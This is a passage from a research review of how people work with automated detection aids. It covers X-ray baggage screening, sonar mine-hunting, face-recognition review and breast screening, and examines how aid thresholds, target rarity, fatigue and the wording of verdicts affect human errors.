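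The mixed detector did as much harm as the miscue-prone one, even though it produced half as many miscues. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners with the miscue-prone detector may have learned that a bag with a wrong frame always had a gun or knife elsewhere in it. With the mixed detector, a bag with a wrong frame might or might not contain a weapon, as at a real checkpoint.

A rough calculation suggests how many more knives operators might miss at a lower threshold. The miscue-prone detector put a false frame on half of the bags with a knife. If the whole 8-point loss came from those bags, each miscue reduced the chance of finding the knife by about 16 points. The same calculation for the mixed detector gives about 32 points. According to Huegli and colleagues, current machines with several X-ray views have false-alarm rates of 6% to 20%. If a lower threshold raised the rate from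 6% to 20%, operators would miss roughly 2 to 5 more knives in every 100, and an airport that tested the new setting only on bombs would not notice.

It is unclear whether the screeners stopped searching early. Their response times did not differ between the groups, but Huegli and colleagues compared times for all bags with a gun or knife, so the comparison could have missed shorter searches of the miscued bags. The screeners also recognised most of the wrong frames, but doing so evidently does not guarantee a thorough search of the rest of the bag.

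Knives were far more common in the experiment than they are at airports. Huegli and colleagues expect miscues to do more harm when prohibited items are rare, because people are then more likely to miss them anyway. They recommend sending every bag with an alarm to a secondary search, whatever the screener thinks of the alarm. A bag with a knife and a miscue would then go to a second screener, who would probably find the knife if they opened the bag, but not if they only tested it for traces of explosive.

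An aid may also detect some kinds of target better than others. Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017), in *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, had 28 soldiers detect simulated people in a virtual environment and identify them as friendly or hostile. The aid highlighted people without indicating which side they were on, but in some conditions it was more likely to detect one side than the other. It helped soldiers detect people, especially in night scenes. Soldiers' criterion for calling a highlighted person hostile shifted with the aid's bias, though by less than it should have.

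If an aid detects hostile people more often than friendly ones, its highlights are a clue to identity. Suppose it detects 90% of hostile people and 60% of friendly ones, and the two are equally common. Then 60% of the people it highlights are hostile, compared with 20% of those it doesn't. An operator who doesn't know about this bias can't use the clue properly. If engineers set a separate threshold for each kind of target, changing one threshold also changes how likely a highlighted target is to be of each kind.

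### When a cue is too convincing

Early quitting affects the search for other targets, but a convincing cue can also make people check the marked object less carefully. Warden and colleagues had 56 students wear a headset that displayed cues over their view of a room. Students studied a picture of an object built from toy blocks for 5 seconds and then looked for it among 48 similar objects. They searched with no cue, an arrow pointing to the object, a small map showing its position, or a picture of it that stayed in view.

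For half the students, 17% of the cues were wrong. On those trials the object was not in the room and the arrow or map indicated a look-alike, so these were false cues rather than miscues. The correct response was to select a blue block that meant "not present".

Students chose correctly 89% of the time when the arrow was right and 13% of the time when it was wrong. Accuracy with the map fell by about as much. With the picture, it fell from 80% to either 43% or 57% (the paper gives both figures). Students who correctly rejected the object the arrow pointed to took 41 seconds on average, and those who accepted it took 11 seconds.

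Warden and colleagues conclude that the most effective cue also produced the most automation bias. But the figures above imply that students were right on about 76% of trials, when always following the arrow would have made them right on 83%. They lost more by rejecting correct arrows than they gained by catching wrong ones. Following the arrow was a good way to score points, though it would be dangerous for someone deciding whether to shoot.

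When the cues were wrong, students did just as badly with the flat map as with the arrow, so the experiment also doesn't show that the arrow was too convincing because it seemed to be part of the scene. Both cues told students where to look but left them to compare the object with a memory, while the picture let them compare the two directly. A clear reference image next to the cue might therefore prevent some of these errors. However, each student saw only two wrong cues of each kind.

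Earlier experiments reviewed by Warden and colleagues found that headset cues made people less likely to notice uncued targets, even when these were more important than the cued one. Yeh and Wickens gave soldiers a cue that was right 85% of the time, either as an arrow in a headset or on a hand-held display. The arrow helped more than the hand-held cue when it was right and did more harm when it was wrong.

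### What fatigue adds

Naval operators often search sonar images after a long day of collecting them at sea, and fatigue might make them search less and depend more on the marks. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*. They analysed data from 36 military personnel with formal training in the task, who stayed awake for about 24 hours and searched realistic sonar images of the seabed in four sessions.

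Operators worked four sessions, at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. They worked without the aid in one of the first two sessions and with it in the other three. The aid marked possible targets of the main type with a dashed circle, and operators accepted or rejected each mark. It missed some targets and marked some harmless objects, but its exact error rates are secret.

While operators were alert, the aid made no clear difference to how many of the main targets they found (79.4% with it and 78.7% without it). Fatigue also made little difference. Operators found 80.5% of the targets after midnight and 78.3% the next morning, when a wrist monitor rated most of them as impaired. They rejected about a fifth of the correct marks and accepted about a quarter of the false ones, and neither share changed reliably as they grew more tired.

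Operators' average confidence in their false reports rose from 2.1 to 2.5 on a five-point scale by the final session, while their confidence in correct reports stayed at about 3.6. The Navy uses these ratings to decide what to send to investigate or destroy a suspected threat, so a tired operator's false reports may waste more resources even if they are no more frequent. Trust in the aid fell from 3.4 to 2.9 on a seven-point scale, although the aid had not changed. Fatigue or repeated use could explain this, since every operator was most tired in the last session.

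Operators also spent less time on the task, averaging 103 minutes with the aid in the daytime and 73 minutes the next morning. They found about as many targets in the shorter time, so practice may have made them faster. But each session had only five main targets, so a small drop in the number found could have gone unnoticed.

The stable hit rate also doesn't show that the aid protected tired operators, because nobody worked without it at night. In an earlier study by the same group, operators performed well through a similar night with no aid, and Smith and colleagues think experience is the more likely explanation. They also don't report separate hit rates for marked and unmarked targets, so tired operators could have found more of the marked targets and missed more of the unmarked ones without changing the total.

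## What the threshold passes on to the human reviewer

The threshold divides images into flagged and unflagged streams, and some workplaces send only the flagged stream to a human reviewer. Moving the threshold changes how many images each stream contains, what share of them contain a target, and how hard the targets are to tell from harmless objects.

The table shows the results for 10,000 images with 100 targets at the two settings of the running example. The reviewer has a d' of 1.5 on the images as a whole. The bottom two rows give the distance between the average target and the average harmless image in each stream, in the same units as d'. One row assumes that different images are difficult for the aid and the reviewer, and the other assumes that their evidence has a correlation of 0.5.

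| | Flagged, A | Flagged, B | Unflagged, A | Unflagged, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images | 1,266 | 2,466 | 8,734 | 7,534 |
| Share with a target | 6.2% | 3.6% | 0.25% | 0.13% |
| Distance, no correlation | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Distance, correlation of 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

### Why the remaining false alarms look like targets

Raising the threshold removes the least target-like false alarms first, because the aid's score measures how much an object resembles a target. A rock that looks only slightly like a mine drops out, while one that scores about as high as a mine stays. The remaining false alarms will be harder for the reviewer to reject if the features that mislead the aid, such as a rounded outline or a long shadow, also mislead the reviewer. If different features mislead the reviewer, the remaining false alarms will be no harder to reject than other harmless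 images.

The correlation r between the aid's scores and the reviewer's evidence measures this overlap. If both follow bell curves, the average false alarm lies closer to the targets, on the reviewer's scale, than the average harmless image does. The difference is

shift = r × φ(t) ÷ F

where F is the aid's false-alarm rate, t is the threshold in standard deviations above the average harmless image, and φ(t) is the height of the normal curve at that point. With a correlation of 0.5, the shift is 0.83 at setting A and 0.65 at the more liberal setting B. The targets that the aid flags are also slightly easier than the average target, which makes up for part of the shift and gives the distances in the table.

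The targets in the unflagged stream are the ones the aid scored lowest. A liberal threshold leaves fewer of them, but they are harder to find. If the aid's evidence and the operator's are correlated, moving from A to B therefore makes flagged images slightly easier to judge and the targets the aid still misses slightly harder. The contingent cutoff model leaves out both changes because it assumes the aid and the operator err independently.

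The shift is much larger at extreme thresholds. An aid might flag only one harmless image in 100,000, a threshold as strict as those face recognition systems use. A correlation of 0.5 would then move the average false alarm 2.2 standard deviations towards the targets. To a reviewer with a d' of 1.5, that false alarm would look more like a target than the average target does.

### How well people catch false matches

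Face recognition software scores the similarity of two photographs and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. A false match, in which the photographs show different people, is a false alarm. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested how well people catch false matches at different thresholds.

The researchers ran four commercial algorithms on passport-style photographs of 2,087 people, making nearly 9 million comparisons in all. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds that would falsely match 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million pairs of different people. The algorithms were similarly accurate, and each missed at most about 1% of true matches at any of these thresholds.

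The four thresholds bound three ranges of scores. The researchers took the three highest-scoring pairs of different people from each range and added the three lowest-scoring pairs of the same person above the strictest threshold. Each of 801 volunteers judged the 12 pairs from one algorithm, with the ranges mixed together. They rated each pair on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" that the people were different to "absolutely certain" that they were the same. The volunteers had no training in comparing faces, no time limit and no information about the algorithm's decisions. The researchers counted "not sure" as "different".

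| | Loosest range | Middle range | Strictest range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm's false-match rate | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million |
| False matches that reviewers accepted | 8.5% | about 10% | 21% |
| Reviewers' d' | 1.81 | 1.70 | 1.24 |
| Reviewers' c | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The 10% figure follows from the published d' and c. Reviewers accepted more than twice as many false matches from the strictest range as from the loosest. They also rejected 33% of the true matches.

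Edakoth and colleagues interpret the lower c in the strictest range as a less conservative criterion. But nobody told reviewers which range a pair came from, and the researchers used the same true matches to calculate c for all three ranges. This fixes the hit rate, so accepting more false matches automatically lowers d' and lowers c by half as much, which is the pattern in the table. The reviewers may therefore have kept the same criterion throughout while the pairs became harder.

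Edakoth and colleagues found that detection of false matches fell from 91.5% to 79%, and that the share of false matches reviewers accepted more than doubled. In their discussion, however, they write that detection fell by more than half.

These rates may be too high or too low for real systems. The researchers chose the highest-scoring pairs in each range, so reviewers would probably catch more of an algorithm's typical errors than they caught in the study. Three-quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may have made reviewers readier to answer "different". In real use, photographs are often worse, and reviewers usually know that the algorithm has reported a match, which could make them accept more of its errors.

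### Do strict thresholds leave more errors?

Edakoth and colleagues warn that strict settings make human review less effective in high-security uses such as law enforcement. Reviewers do catch a smaller share of errors at strict settings, but they also have far fewer to catch. In a million comparisons of different people, the loosest range contains about 900 false matches and the strictest about 9. At the rates in the experiment, reviewers would accept about 77 of the 900 and 2 of the 9.

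A system with a loose threshold also reports every pair in the stricter ranges, so the totals for a whole system are slightly different:

| Threshold's false-match rate | False matches per million comparisons | False matches that reviewers accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | about 88 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | about 12 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 2 or 3 |

Tightening the threshold from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 therefore reduces the final number of false matches by a factor of at least 30, even though reviewers accept a larger share of those that remain. (The last row is a range because the experiment did not test the one pair in a million that scores above the strictest threshold.)

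The warning matters more when a strict threshold is combined with more comparisons. A passport gate compares a traveller with one photograph, but a police search may compare one face with millions. At a false-match rate of 1 in 100,000, a search of 10 million photographs would produce about 100 false matches, and reviewers would accept at least 21 of them. A larger database is also more likely to contain someone who looks extremely similar to the person being searched for. An agency that tightens its threshold because its database has grown may therefore give reviewers as many false matches as before, and these may be harder to recognise as false.

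Human reviewers also reject some true matches, and a strict threshold doesn't reduce that loss. If a system reports 100 true matches and reviewers reject a third of them, they lose 33 whatever the threshold. In a million comparisons, they would remove more than 900 false matches at the loosest threshold in the table but only 7 or 8 at the strictest. The true matches in the experiment were unusually difficult, so 33 is probably too high. Even so, at a strict threshold, untrained reviewers could reject more correct matches than wrong ones.

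### Errors that people and algorithms share

Two algorithms that make equally few errors can still differ in how many of those errors people catch. In the strictest range, reviewers had a d' of 1.44 on pairs from one of the four algorithms and 1.06 on pairs from another. The published d' and c imply that reviewers accepted about 17% of false matches from the first and 29% from the second. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that some algorithms may rely more than others on the features that people use, and they recommend testing this before choosing an algorithm.

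The study's data can't show which algorithm to buy. Each algorithm's result in a given range depends on only three pairs of faces, so a single pair of lookalikes could account for much of the difference between algorithms. About 200 people judged each set, which gives a precise estimate of how people judge those three pairs but not of how they would judge the algorithm's other errors.

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) found a similar problem in passport applications. Participants tried to find a person in lists of similar faces that software had selected from a large passport database. They made errors on more than half of the adult faces and more than 60% of the children's, much higher error rates than in earlier face-matching studies. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Edakoth and colleagues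 cite other research in which trained facial examiners did better, so experience with the software may not replace training in comparing faces.

Human reviewers may miss an algorithm's errors even on cases that people find easy. Carragher and Hancock included a simulated system that erred only on pairs that people judged with more than 89% accuracy, yet participants who saw its verdicts often failed to correct its errors.

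When nobody reviews what the aid leaves unflagged, the targets it misses stay missed, even if a person could have found them. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* examines a system in which eye specialists see only the images that an AI has flagged. A threshold that flagged more images recovered some missed cases of diabetic retinopathy with little extra review. For age-related macular degeneration, it recovered few missed cases and required much more extra review.

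Some of the missed cases of macular degeneration had atypical features or looked like other diseases. They may have scored too low for a moderate change in the threshold to catch them. Engineers can check for this by looking at how far below the threshold an aid's missed targets score. If most are just below it, lowering the threshold slightly will catch them. If most are far below it, the same change will mostly add false alarms, and a person would have to review at least some of the unflagged images to find the missed targets.

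### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment on this effect in visual search, in which Wolfe and colleagues cut prevalence from 50% to 1% and the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition where targets were present in 1–30% of cases and one where they were present in 40–60%. People had a much more conservative criterion when targets were rare, but their d' did not change reliably. The criterion shift averaged 1.8 times the standard deviation between people. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so this average may be too high.

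A leading explanation for why people miss rare targets is that they require more evidence before calling an object a target and give up sooner when they haven't found one. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes most of the misses to lapses of attention. Its 60 participants searched for targets that were present in either 10% or 50% of trials. If this explanation is right, asking operators to report more of the objects they are unsure about would recover few of the missed targets, because the operators weren't paying attention when those targets appeared.

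Professionals show the effect too. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that breast-screening specialists missed cancers when 1% of cases had cancer, but found those same cancers when half did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, airport screeners are also susceptible, and the effect has been hard to reduce.

A more conservative criterion makes sense if the aim is to make the fewest errors. When only 1% of images contain a target and both kinds of error are equally bad, an ideal operator with a d' of 1.5 would find only about 1% of the targets, because almost every extra report would be wrong. But in a search for mines or cancers, a miss is so much worse than a false alarm that the usual shift toward a conservative criterion can do far more harm through extra misses than it prevents by avoiding false alarms.

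### Rare targets with an aid

Targets are more common in the images an aid flags, and rarer in the rest, than in the full set. Reviewers should therefore be somewhat more willing to accept a flag at setting A, where 6.2% of flagged images contain a target, than at setting B, where 3.6% do. The difference between settings may be small, however. In Caruso and colleagues' data, each percentage-point difference in prevalence went with a criterion shift of about 0.05 standard deviations, so the 2.6-point difference here would shift the criterion by about 0.14.

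An operator who searches the unflagged stream and misses nothing will find a target in about one image in 400 at setting A and one in 750 at setting B. Few experiments have tested a prevalence below 1%, so nobody can say with much confidence how many of these targets an operator would miss. The targets are also likely to be difficult to spot, as the correlation in the first table shows.

Feedback makes the low-prevalence effect larger. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted by almost one standard deviation more when participants learned after every image whether they were right. They suggest that repeatedly hearing "correct" after answering "no target" strengthens the habit of giving that answer. Laboratory studies may therefore overestimate the effect for operators at sea, who seldom learn whether their answers were right.

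Judging a flagged object may also differ from searching a whole image. When people classify one object at a time without feedback, they sometimes become readier to call it a target as targets become rarer. Caruso and colleagues also cite a face-matching experiment in which people missed a larger share of mismatches when mismatches were rare, but only if they received feedback. A reviewer who gets no feedback on flagged objects might therefore show little of the low-prevalence effect, while a colleague searching the unflagged images could still stop too soon.

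### Can an aid prevent these misses?

Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett, in *Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs*, varied target prevalence and how an aid displayed its classification. They analysed data from 56 students who judged whether bars on a screen were short or long, a task framed as checking whether a factory had the right amount of raw material. Long bars made up 10% of trials for one group and 50% for the other. The aid was correct 95% of the time and showed its classification by colouring either the bar or a line marking the midpoint between the average short and long bars. Students also did the task with the line uncoloured and with no support.

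The display did not remove the low-prevalence effect. When long bars were rare, students' average c was 0.57, compared with 0.02 when the two kinds of bar were equally common, and no display clearly changed it. They also answered faster when long bars were rare, in 0.46 seconds rather than 0.74. In the easier version of the task, students whose aid coloured the bar missed about 56% of long bars when these were rare and 18% when they were common.

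The coloured line improved d' from 1.73 with no support to 2.14, but students responded more slowly with the aid. Kneeland and colleagues found no benefit from the line at either prevalence on efficiency measures based on response times, including one that also counted accuracy.

The aid may have prevented so few misses because of when its verdict appeared. The delay after the bar varied from trial to trial and averaged 0.68 seconds, so an answer given at 0.5 seconds would have come before the verdict on almost half the trials. Students who expected a short bar could therefore answer before seeing the verdict. The experiment thus provides little evidence about a sonar or X-ray aid that displays its marks as soon as the image appears.

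In Kunar (2022), *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants searched breast X-rays for rare cancers. They missed fewer overall when the aid's marks appeared after their own search than when the marks appeared with the image, and their false alarms did not increase. This may be because the later marks prompt a second look and can't cut the first search short. Mueller (2024), *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, reports that an aid also helped with rare mismatches in face matching, but could bias its users.

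Testing an aid on a set where targets are more common than in ordinary use can misrepresent its effect on the reviewer's criterion. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compares three readings of the same 758 breast examinations, half of them from women with cancer. The original radiologists read them during ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. Other radiologists later read them as a set, with and without an AI aid. Engineers had chosen the aid's threshold for ordinary screening.

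| | Cancers flagged | Healthy cases flagged | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original screening, no aid | 64% | 4% | +0.67 |
| Later study, no aid | 84% | 33% | −0.28 |
| Later study, with the aid | 78% | 15% | +0.13 |
| Aid alone | 69% | 4% | +0.63 |

Radiologists in the later study were much more willing to flag a case than those in ordinary screening had been, probably in part because half the cases had cancer. The aid made them more conservative, so they flagged 23 fewer cancers and 69 fewer healthy cases. In ordinary screening, the radiologists' criterion was already about as conservative as the aid's threshold, so the same aid might not make them miss as many additional cancers. The two groups were made up of different radiologists, so cancer prevalence may not explain the whole difference between them.

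## The same verdict in different words and statistics

The rarity of targets also affects how operators understand an aid's record. When 1% of images contain a target, setting B, the more liberal setting of the running example, finds 90% of targets, but 96 in 100 of its flags are wrong. The first figure makes the aid sound dependable, while the second makes it sound useless. The wording of a verdict, such as "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely", can also change what people do, even if the aid flags the same images.

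### When two messages carry the same information

Two messages are equivalent if an ideal user could work out either one from the other. "The aid is right on 83% of images" and "the aid is wrong on 17% of images" are equivalent because the user can subtract either percentage from 100 to get the other. Silence and the message "no target detected" are equivalent for an operator who knows that the aid has examined the image, but not for one who suspects that it has crashed.

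An aid's hit and false-alarm rates are equivalent to its positive and negative predictive values (PPV and NPV) only for someone who knows how common targets are. A display that adds information, such as the aid's score, is not equivalent to one that shows only yes or no, because many scores produce the same answer.

An ideal user would respond the same way to two equivalent messages. If real people respond differently, the cause must be the wording, the emphasis or the arithmetic they have to do. Professionals are affected too. In an experiment with 60 senior police officers, positive and negative descriptions of a counterterrorism technique's results led to different opinions of its accuracy and different recommendations, at least when the descriptions used numbers. However, the officers were judging whether to adopt a technique, not whether to accept an alarm.

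### One aid, four descriptions

At a prevalence of 1%, all four of these statements are true of setting B:

| What the operator learns | What it invites the operator to do |
| --- | --- |
| The aid flags 90% of targets | Accept flags |
| 3.6% of flags mark a target | Dismiss flags |
| The aid misses 10% of targets | Search the unflagged images |
| 99.87% of unflagged images contain no target | Skip the unflagged images |

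The first two statements differ because the 90% is a share of the 100 images with a target, while the 3.6% is a share of the 2,466 flagged images. To get from one to the other, the operator has to know how many harmless images there are, because these produce the other 2,376 flags. If half the images contained a target, 79% of the same aid's flags would be right.

An operator who mistook the hit rate for the PPV would expect about 2,200 of the 2,466 flags to mark a target, when only 90 do. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, give three reasons why people make such mistakes. They may not know the prevalence and have to guess it, they may know it but ignore it, or they may confuse the chance of an alarm when there is a target with the chance of a target when there is an alarm.

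Earlier research that Du and colleagues cite found that people reason more accurately with counts than with probabilities. For setting B, an operator could be told that 100 of 10,000 images contain a target, and that the aid flags 90 of these and 2,376 of the others. The hit rate, the false-alarm rate, the prevalence and both predictive values all follow from those four numbers.

People can misinterpret the PPV too. Du and colleagues describe an airport aid that is right on 95% of bags with a threat and 95% of bags without one. If 1% of bags contain a threat, only 16% of the alarms are real. They conclude that, leaving aside the serious consequences of a missed threat, the officer needs to check only 16 of every 100 alarms by hand. But the officer doesn't know which 16 are real, and checking 16 at random would find only about 16% of the threats the aid had detected.

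The choice of statistic can also determine whether a lower threshold looks like an improvement. Moving from the more conservative setting A to setting B raises the hit rate from 78% to 90% but lowers the PPV from 6.2% to 3.6%. Operators will think the aid has improved if they hear only the hit rates, and that it has become worse if they hear only the PPVs.

### Hit rates or predictive values

Du and colleagues tested how people respond to different statistics about the same aid. Sixty university students did a task like Schuler and Yang's, tracking a drifting circle while an aid checked four photographs for a person. To check the photographs themselves, the students had to leave the tracking display, and each switch took half a second. On each 10-second trial they could earn up to 10 points for tracking and 5 for a correct decision, with fewer points for a slow hit.

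Each student completed 50 trials with a weaker aid (d' of 1.5) and 50 with a stronger one (d' of 3). Both aids had a slightly liberal threshold, and 30% of trials contained a threat. One group learned the aid's PPV and NPV, another its overall share of correct verdicts, and a third its hit and correct-rejection rates. The experimenters explained each group's statistics, made sure each student could calculate them, and kept the figures on screen throughout.

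| | PPV and NPV | Overall share correct | Hit and correct-rejection rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Weaker aid:** figures shown | 54% and 92% | 74% | 87% and 69% |
| Silences accepted unchecked | 84% | 47% | 38% |
| Alarms accepted unchecked | 18% | 32% | 33% |
| Average score out of 15 | 10.97 | 10.58 | 9.93 |
| **Stronger aid:** figures shown | 78% and 97% | 90% | 93% and 89% |
| Silences accepted unchecked | 91% | 80% | 60% |
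| Alarms accepted unchecked | 48% | 58% | 55% |
| Average score out of 15 | 12.22 | 12.15 | 11.38 |

Students who knew the predictive values relied on the aid's silence much more than the others. The differences in compliance, trust and the accuracy of decisions about the photographs could be due to chance. The group given hit and correct-rejection rates had the lowest total score because its members spent more time checking photographs and tracked less well.

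These results fit the idea that students read the correct-rejection rate as the chance that a silence was right. For the weaker aid, they would have believed that 69% of silences were correct, when 92% were. The same confusion should have made them too ready to accept alarms, because they would have mistaken the 87% hit rate for the chance that an alarm was right, which was 54%. Compliance did differ in that direction, but not reliably. A simpler explanation is that people trust silence more when they see a larger number next to it, whether or not they understand what it means. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the larger number was also the correct one.

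The three descriptions were not strictly equivalent, because the students did not know the prevalence and could have estimated it only gradually, from the feedback after each trial. Someone who knew the prevalence could calculate predictive values from the hit and correct-rejection rates, but not from the overall share correct. Yet the group that saw only the overall share correct scored higher than the group that saw hit and correct-rejection rates. The extra detail evidently did not help people who could not easily apply it. Knocton and colleagues' students likewise did not find mines more reliably when they knew the sonar aid's false-alarm rate.

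Du and colleagues treat the negative predictive value, the share of an aid's silences that are correct, as the ideal rate of reliance. By that standard, students should have relied on the weaker aid 92% of the times it stayed silent and checked the other 8%. But an ideal operator would check either every silence or none, because they all look the same. Checking could gain at most 0.4 points per silence on average (8% of 5 points), so it was worthwhile only if the time away from tracking lost fewer points than that. If it lost more, even the students who knew the predictive values checked too often.

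### False alarms that make no false claim

In the drone and gauge experiments, false alarms may have done more harm than misses only because they were easier to notice. Rice and McCarley (2011), in *Effects of response bias and judgment framing on operator use*, removed this difference. Young adults searched simulated X-ray images of baggage with one of two equally reliable aids, one prone to false alarms and the other to misses. The aid gave its verdict in a text message at the start of every trial, and a second message gave feedback after the trial, so a miss was as visible on the screen as a false alarm.

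In the first experiment, false alarms still led to poorer performance than misses and made people use the aid less. In the second, the aid's false alarms were neutral messages instead of explicit misjudgments, and the gap between the effects of the two kinds of error shrank. A neutral message is not a claim that the bag contains a target, so finding the bag harmless does not prove the message wrong.

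Rice and McCarley conclude that false alarms and misses differ in cognitive salience, or how much an error stands out in a person's mind and not just on the screen. Their first experiment rules out visibility as the whole explanation. The second suggests that part of the harm comes from receiving a message from the aid that turns out to be false. Alternatively, people may find a neutral message easier to overrule, and so accept fewer false alarms without thinking any better of the aid.

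A designer who copied the idea would have to use the same neutral message for true alarms. If only false alarms had neutral wording, the message would reveal which alarms were false and would no longer be equivalent to the original. Using the neutral message for both would make true alarms less emphatic too, and people might accept fewer of them.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, offer two explanations for the asymmetry in their digit-search experiment, where both kinds of error were also equally visible. People may pay closer attention to trials with an alarm, which is close to Rice and McCarley's idea, or they may fear causing a miss more than causing a false alarm.

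Fear of misses alone does not easily explain why neutral wording helped in the baggage task, because the wording did not change the consequences of a miss. But in some tasks there may be no asymmetry for neutral wording to reduce, since Bartlett and McCarley found none in their own baggage experiment.

### "Present", "likely" or no message

In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) varied the wording of the verdicts from a yes-or-no aid for breast screening. Across four experiments, 152 people without medical training each judged 300 breast X-rays, 30 of which contained a simulated cancer. The aid's verdict appeared as text beside the image, with no marks on the image to direct attention to a particular spot. Participants knew that the aid was sometimes wrong but not how often, and they received no feedback after practice.

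The aid flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images in every experiment. Only the messages differed:

| Experiment | Message on flagged images | Message on unflagged images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Cancer Present | none |
| 2 | Cancer Likely | none |
| 3 | Cancer Present | Cancer Absent |
| 4 | Cancer Likely | Cancer Not Likely |

Participants missed more cancers when the aid gave a message on every image than when it gave one only on flagged images. The first of the four versions led to the fewest misses. False alarms did not differ reliably between versions, and participants reported a cancer on 16% or 17% of images with each.

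Patterson and Kunar had expected an explicit "absent" message to do harm. With no message, people have to decide for themselves when they have looked enough, while "Cancer Absent" gives them a reason to stop. Participants knew what the aid's messages would be and could tell that no message meant no detection, so an ideal user would treat the two alike. The comparison is therefore a fairly clean test of wording, although each version had a different group of participants.

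The evidence that "present" is better than "likely" is weaker. The first version had the fewest misses, and people were more sensitive overall with "present", but the choice between the two words had no reliable effect on misses across the four experiments. With the second version, participants also missed more cancers when the aid flagged them than when it didn't, which Patterson and Kunar can't explain.

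"Present" and "likely" may not have been equivalent for these participants either. Someone who doesn't know how accurate an aid is could reasonably take "likely" to mean that a cancer is less certain. Both words overstated the case, because only 18% of the flagged images contained a cancer. At setting B and a prevalence of 1%, "present" would be wrong on 96% of flags. Lowering an aid's threshold makes the same wording less accurate.

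Patterson and Kunar measured over-reliance as the difference in errors between flagged and unflagged images. By this measure, "likely" did better than "present", because the difference in misses was smaller. But an ideal operator with two criteria would also miss more cancers in unflagged images, so a smaller difference isn't necessarily an improvement. Total misses and false alarms are a better guide to which message to use, and they favour "Cancer Present" on flagged images only. Patterson and Kunar recommend testing that version in clinics.

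### Warning people that the aid makes mistakes

Three earlier experiments at the same university, Warwick, tested whether a warning could make people less dependent on an aid. Each had two groups of about 20 people without medical training, who searched breast X-rays for targets with an aid that drew red boxes on some of the images. Of the images with a target, 60% had a box on the target, 20% had a box in the wrong place, and 20% had no box. The aid put a box on a quarter of the images without a target.

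In the first experiment, one group read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers, and the other read that the boxes could make them miss a cancer if they used them incorrectly. The two groups made about the same number of errors. In the second experiment, the experimenters told one group to use the boxes and warned the other that the boxes were often wrong and should be ignored. The warned group missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place and wrongly reported cancer in fewer healthy images that had a box. It found correctly marked cancers about as often as the other group did. The evidence for the two improvements was weak, because the data were only about twice as probable if the groups really differed as if they did not.

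The third experiment repeated the stronger warning with cancers in 10% of images instead of 50%, which is closer to real screening, where cancers are rarer still. The warned group again made fewer false alarms, but this time it did not reliably miss fewer cancers.

The stronger version described the aid and also told people to ignore it, so the order alone may have produced the effect. The comparison group was told to use the boxes, and no group went without instructions. Some of the difference may therefore come from the comparison group using the boxes more than it otherwise would have, rather than from the other group using them less.

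The accuracy of the warning also depended on prevalence. In the second experiment, 57% of the boxes marked a cancer, so a warning that they were often wrong was fair but gave little information about how useful they were. In the third, only 20% of the boxes marked a cancer, although the aid's hit and false-alarm rates had not changed. Ignoring the boxes would have been a mistake in either experiment, since they appeared on 80% of images with a cancer and 25% of those without one. The warned participants did not ignore them completely, which may be why they still found the correctly marked cancers.

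### When wording makes no difference

*Decision-Making Framing in Facial Image Comparison* (Baker and Bindemann, 2025) varied the wording of the user's answers instead of the aid's verdict. Participants decided, without an aid, whether two photographs showed the same person. The alternative to "same" was "different" for one group, "not same" for a second, and "proceed to next trial" for a third. Earlier work with simple striped patterns had found that people answered "A" faster when choosing between "A" and "not A" than between "A" and "B". Baker and Bindemann therefore expected the second and third wordings to make people more inclined to answer "same".

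In the first experiment, with 90 people, the wording had no reliable effect on accuracy, sensitivity, criterion or relative response times. In the second, 189 people each answered under two sets of instructions. This experiment was large enough to detect a small effect, but again found none. When Baker and Bindemann combined data from 290 people across their experiments, the results for criterion were nearly eight times as probable if the wording had no effect as if it had one.

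The third experiment, with 208 people, also varied the share of pairs that showed the same person. Participants knew whether it was 50% or 80%. Those in the 80% group were much readier to answer "same", even on the 40 pairs that both groups saw. The wording of the answers still made no difference. People can therefore use prevalence when they know it and can apply it directly, and these participants did so without feedback or a reward for accuracy.

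This suggests that Du and colleagues' students had trouble with the calculation or did not know the prevalence of threats, rather than simply not caring about it. An experimenter could find out which by telling people the prevalence along with the hit and correct-rejection rates, or by giving them all the counts, both of which Du and colleagues suggest as further tests.

### Salience, prevalence or the default response?

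Neglect of prevalence can explain Du and colleagues' results but not those of Patterson and Kunar, whose four groups all saw the same share of cancers and received no figures about the aid. It also doesn't explain why neutral wording reduced the harm from false alarms, because the reworded message contained no statistic to convert.

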